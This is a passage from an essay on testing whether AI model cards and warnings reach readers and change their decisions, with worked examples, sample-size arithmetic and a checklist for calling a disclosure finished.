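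The warnings may even have made some users less careful. One participant felt more comfortable trusting answers that the tool hadn't flagged. But in an earlier test, the checker had agreed with human judges only 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained a problem.

People also find it hard to tell what has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, each with customer reviews and an AI summary. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their opinions more. The summaries had more influence on people who saw them before the reviews.

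A reader who has misunderstood a warning usually doesn't know it, so she can't report it in a rating. She may also be rating how pleasant the page was to read, or being polite to the people who paid her. In several experiments on reasoning traces, people preferred layouts that didn't improve their judgement. An author will learn more by asking readers "What will you do differently after reading this?" and checking whether their answers make sense.

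### Measure who opens it and how far they read

Testing should start by measuring how many readers never reach the important part of a disclosure. A company can publish the document online in separate sections and give each business customer its own link. It can then count how many customers open the document, how many reach a particular warning and whether they stay long enough to read it. It should count firms rather than clicks, and record whether each firm looked before or after making its decision. ONC had no such counts when it judged whether hospitals used medical model cards.

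Suppose 200 firms use a model whose card has an important warning on page 30. The model's developer finds that 60% of the firms open the card and 40% of those reach the warning. Interviews suggest that half of the firms that reach the warning understand it, and that half of those can act on it, which leaves only 12 firms.

The company could move the warning to page one, where perhaps 90% of the firms that open the card would see it, or leave it on page 30 and rewrite it so that 80% of readers understand it.

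| Firms that... | Now | Moved to page one | Rewritten | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the model | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Open the card | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Reach the warning | 48 | 108 | 48 | 108 |
| Understand it | 24 | 54 | 38 | 86 |
| Can act on it | **12** | **27** | **19** | **43** |

Moving the warning takes a few minutes and does more good than rewriting it. The most that fixing any one step could achieve is the present total, 12, divided by that step's success rate. Even a rewrite that every reader understood would raise the total only to 24. Getting every firm to open the card would raise it to 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, and giving every firm a way to act would raise it to 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24.

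The table optimistically assumes that the extra readers on page one would be as careful as those who now get to page 30. But even if only about a quarter of the 60 additional firms understood the warning, moving it would do as much good as the rewrite. Marotta-Wurgler's result is a reason for caution about a different change, making the link to the card more prominent, because people uninterested in a document may ignore a larger link to it.

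### Ask questions with known answers

A comprehension test shows whether readers understood the document. The author should recruit people who do the recipients' job, give each person one version at random, and let them keep it open while they answer. Another group should answer without any document, because some readers will already know or guess the answers.

Some questions should ask readers to find a fact, and others to apply it. For the card that reports an 18% error rate on acceptable comments about disability, an author could ask:

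1. A site receives 500 acceptable comments about disability in a month. About how many will the model wrongly flag? (90)
2. How well does the model work on comments in Spanish? (The card doesn't say.)
3. What does the author recommend for a site that deletes flagged comments automatically? (Have a moderator check them first, or choose another model if disability is a common subject.)

A reader could answer the last question by copying a sentence, but the other two show whether she can use the number and recognise what the author hasn't tested. Each question needs an agreed answer before the test begins, or the author will be tempted to accept wrong answers that sound reasonable.

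The number of readers needed depends on the size of the improvement the author wants to detect. For one question and two versions of a document, the usual formula is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of readers for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who answer correctly. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 50% to 65%:

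> n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166.4

The author therefore needs 167 readers per version, or 334 in all. Detecting a rise to 75% would take 55 per version, while detecting a rise to 60% would take 385. If she also wants to test the same people six weeks later, she would need about 232 per version, assuming she loses 28% of them by then, as Brick and colleagues did.

An author with no budget can still ask eight people to read the document aloud and explain each sentence. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a phrase, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will (1 − 0.7⁸). Eight readers are too few to show that one version is better than another, but they can reveal what needs rewriting before the larger test.

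### Give readers a decision that the information should change

Readers may understand a warning and still choose badly, so the next test should include a choice with a right answer. Brick and colleagues couldn't score their participants' choices because neither treatment was clearly better. The heartburn trial was more informative about choices because one of the drugs was clearly better.

A good test includes one case where the warning should change the reader's choice and another where it shouldn't. Of the two comment filters, model A makes fewer mistakes than model B on most comments but more on those about disability. A reader choosing between them should pick B for a disability charity's forum and A for a recipe site where hardly anyone mentions disability.

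Someone frightened by model A's 18% error rate on comments about disability would choose model B both times, and someone who ignored it might choose A both times. Each would get one answer right, so the author should count the readers who get both right. If every reader guessed, a quarter would get both right. Half of the readers should see model B's card first, because Wang and colleagues found that order can affect judgement.

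### Follow up on real decisions

People taking part in a test pay more attention than they would at work, and their choices have no real consequences for them, so the company should also check after publication whether customers changed a setting, added a human reviewer or chose a different model. The fairest way to compare versions is to send the new one to a random half of customers a few weeks before the rest. If the warning concerns serious harm, the company should test the wording on volunteers first, then send the better version to everyone at once.

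In the example of the 200 firms, moving the warning to page one would raise the share that reach it from 24% to 54%. The company could detect this increase with 38 firms per version, according to the formula. The share able to act on the warning would rise only from 6% to 13.5%, and detecting that would take 242 firms per version, more than the company has. The company can reasonably use its own customers to test whether people find the warning, and volunteers to test whether they understand it and choose well.

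Counting accidents is even less likely to give a clear answer. As with outbreaks of food poisoning, a few serious AI incidents could cause most of a year's harm, and the number of incidents could fall for reasons unrelated to the disclosure. If the company has to compare customers before and after a change, it should make the same comparison for customers who received nothing new.

### A checklist for calling a disclosure finished

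The author should set a pass mark for each measurement before testing begins, based on how much harm a mistake would do. An error rate of one reader in ten may be tolerable for a warning about lost comments, but would be far too high for one about the dose of a medicine.

| Question | Measurement | Keep working if... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the right people open it in time? | Firms that opened it before deciding, as a share of all firms that made the decision | Most openings come after the decision |
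| Do they reach the important item? | Firms that had it on screen long enough to read, as a share of those that opened the document | Many leave before they reach it |
| Do they understand it? | Correct answers, compared with readers of the old version and people who saw no document | They do no better than people who saw nothing |
| Do they know what nobody has tested? | Correct answers to questions that the document doesn't cover | They guess instead of answering "it doesn't say" |
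| Do they choose better? | Share who choose correctly both when the warning matters and when it doesn't | They make the same choice in both cases |
| Do people who read only a summary get the same message? | Correct answers from people who saw only a news report or an AI summary | They miss the conditions attached to a result |
| Does anyone act on it? | Settings changed, reviewers added or products refused, compared with similar firms that haven't received it | A large enough test finds no difference |
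| Is it up to date? | Share of the figures that come from tests of the current model | The figure behind the main warning comes from an older one |
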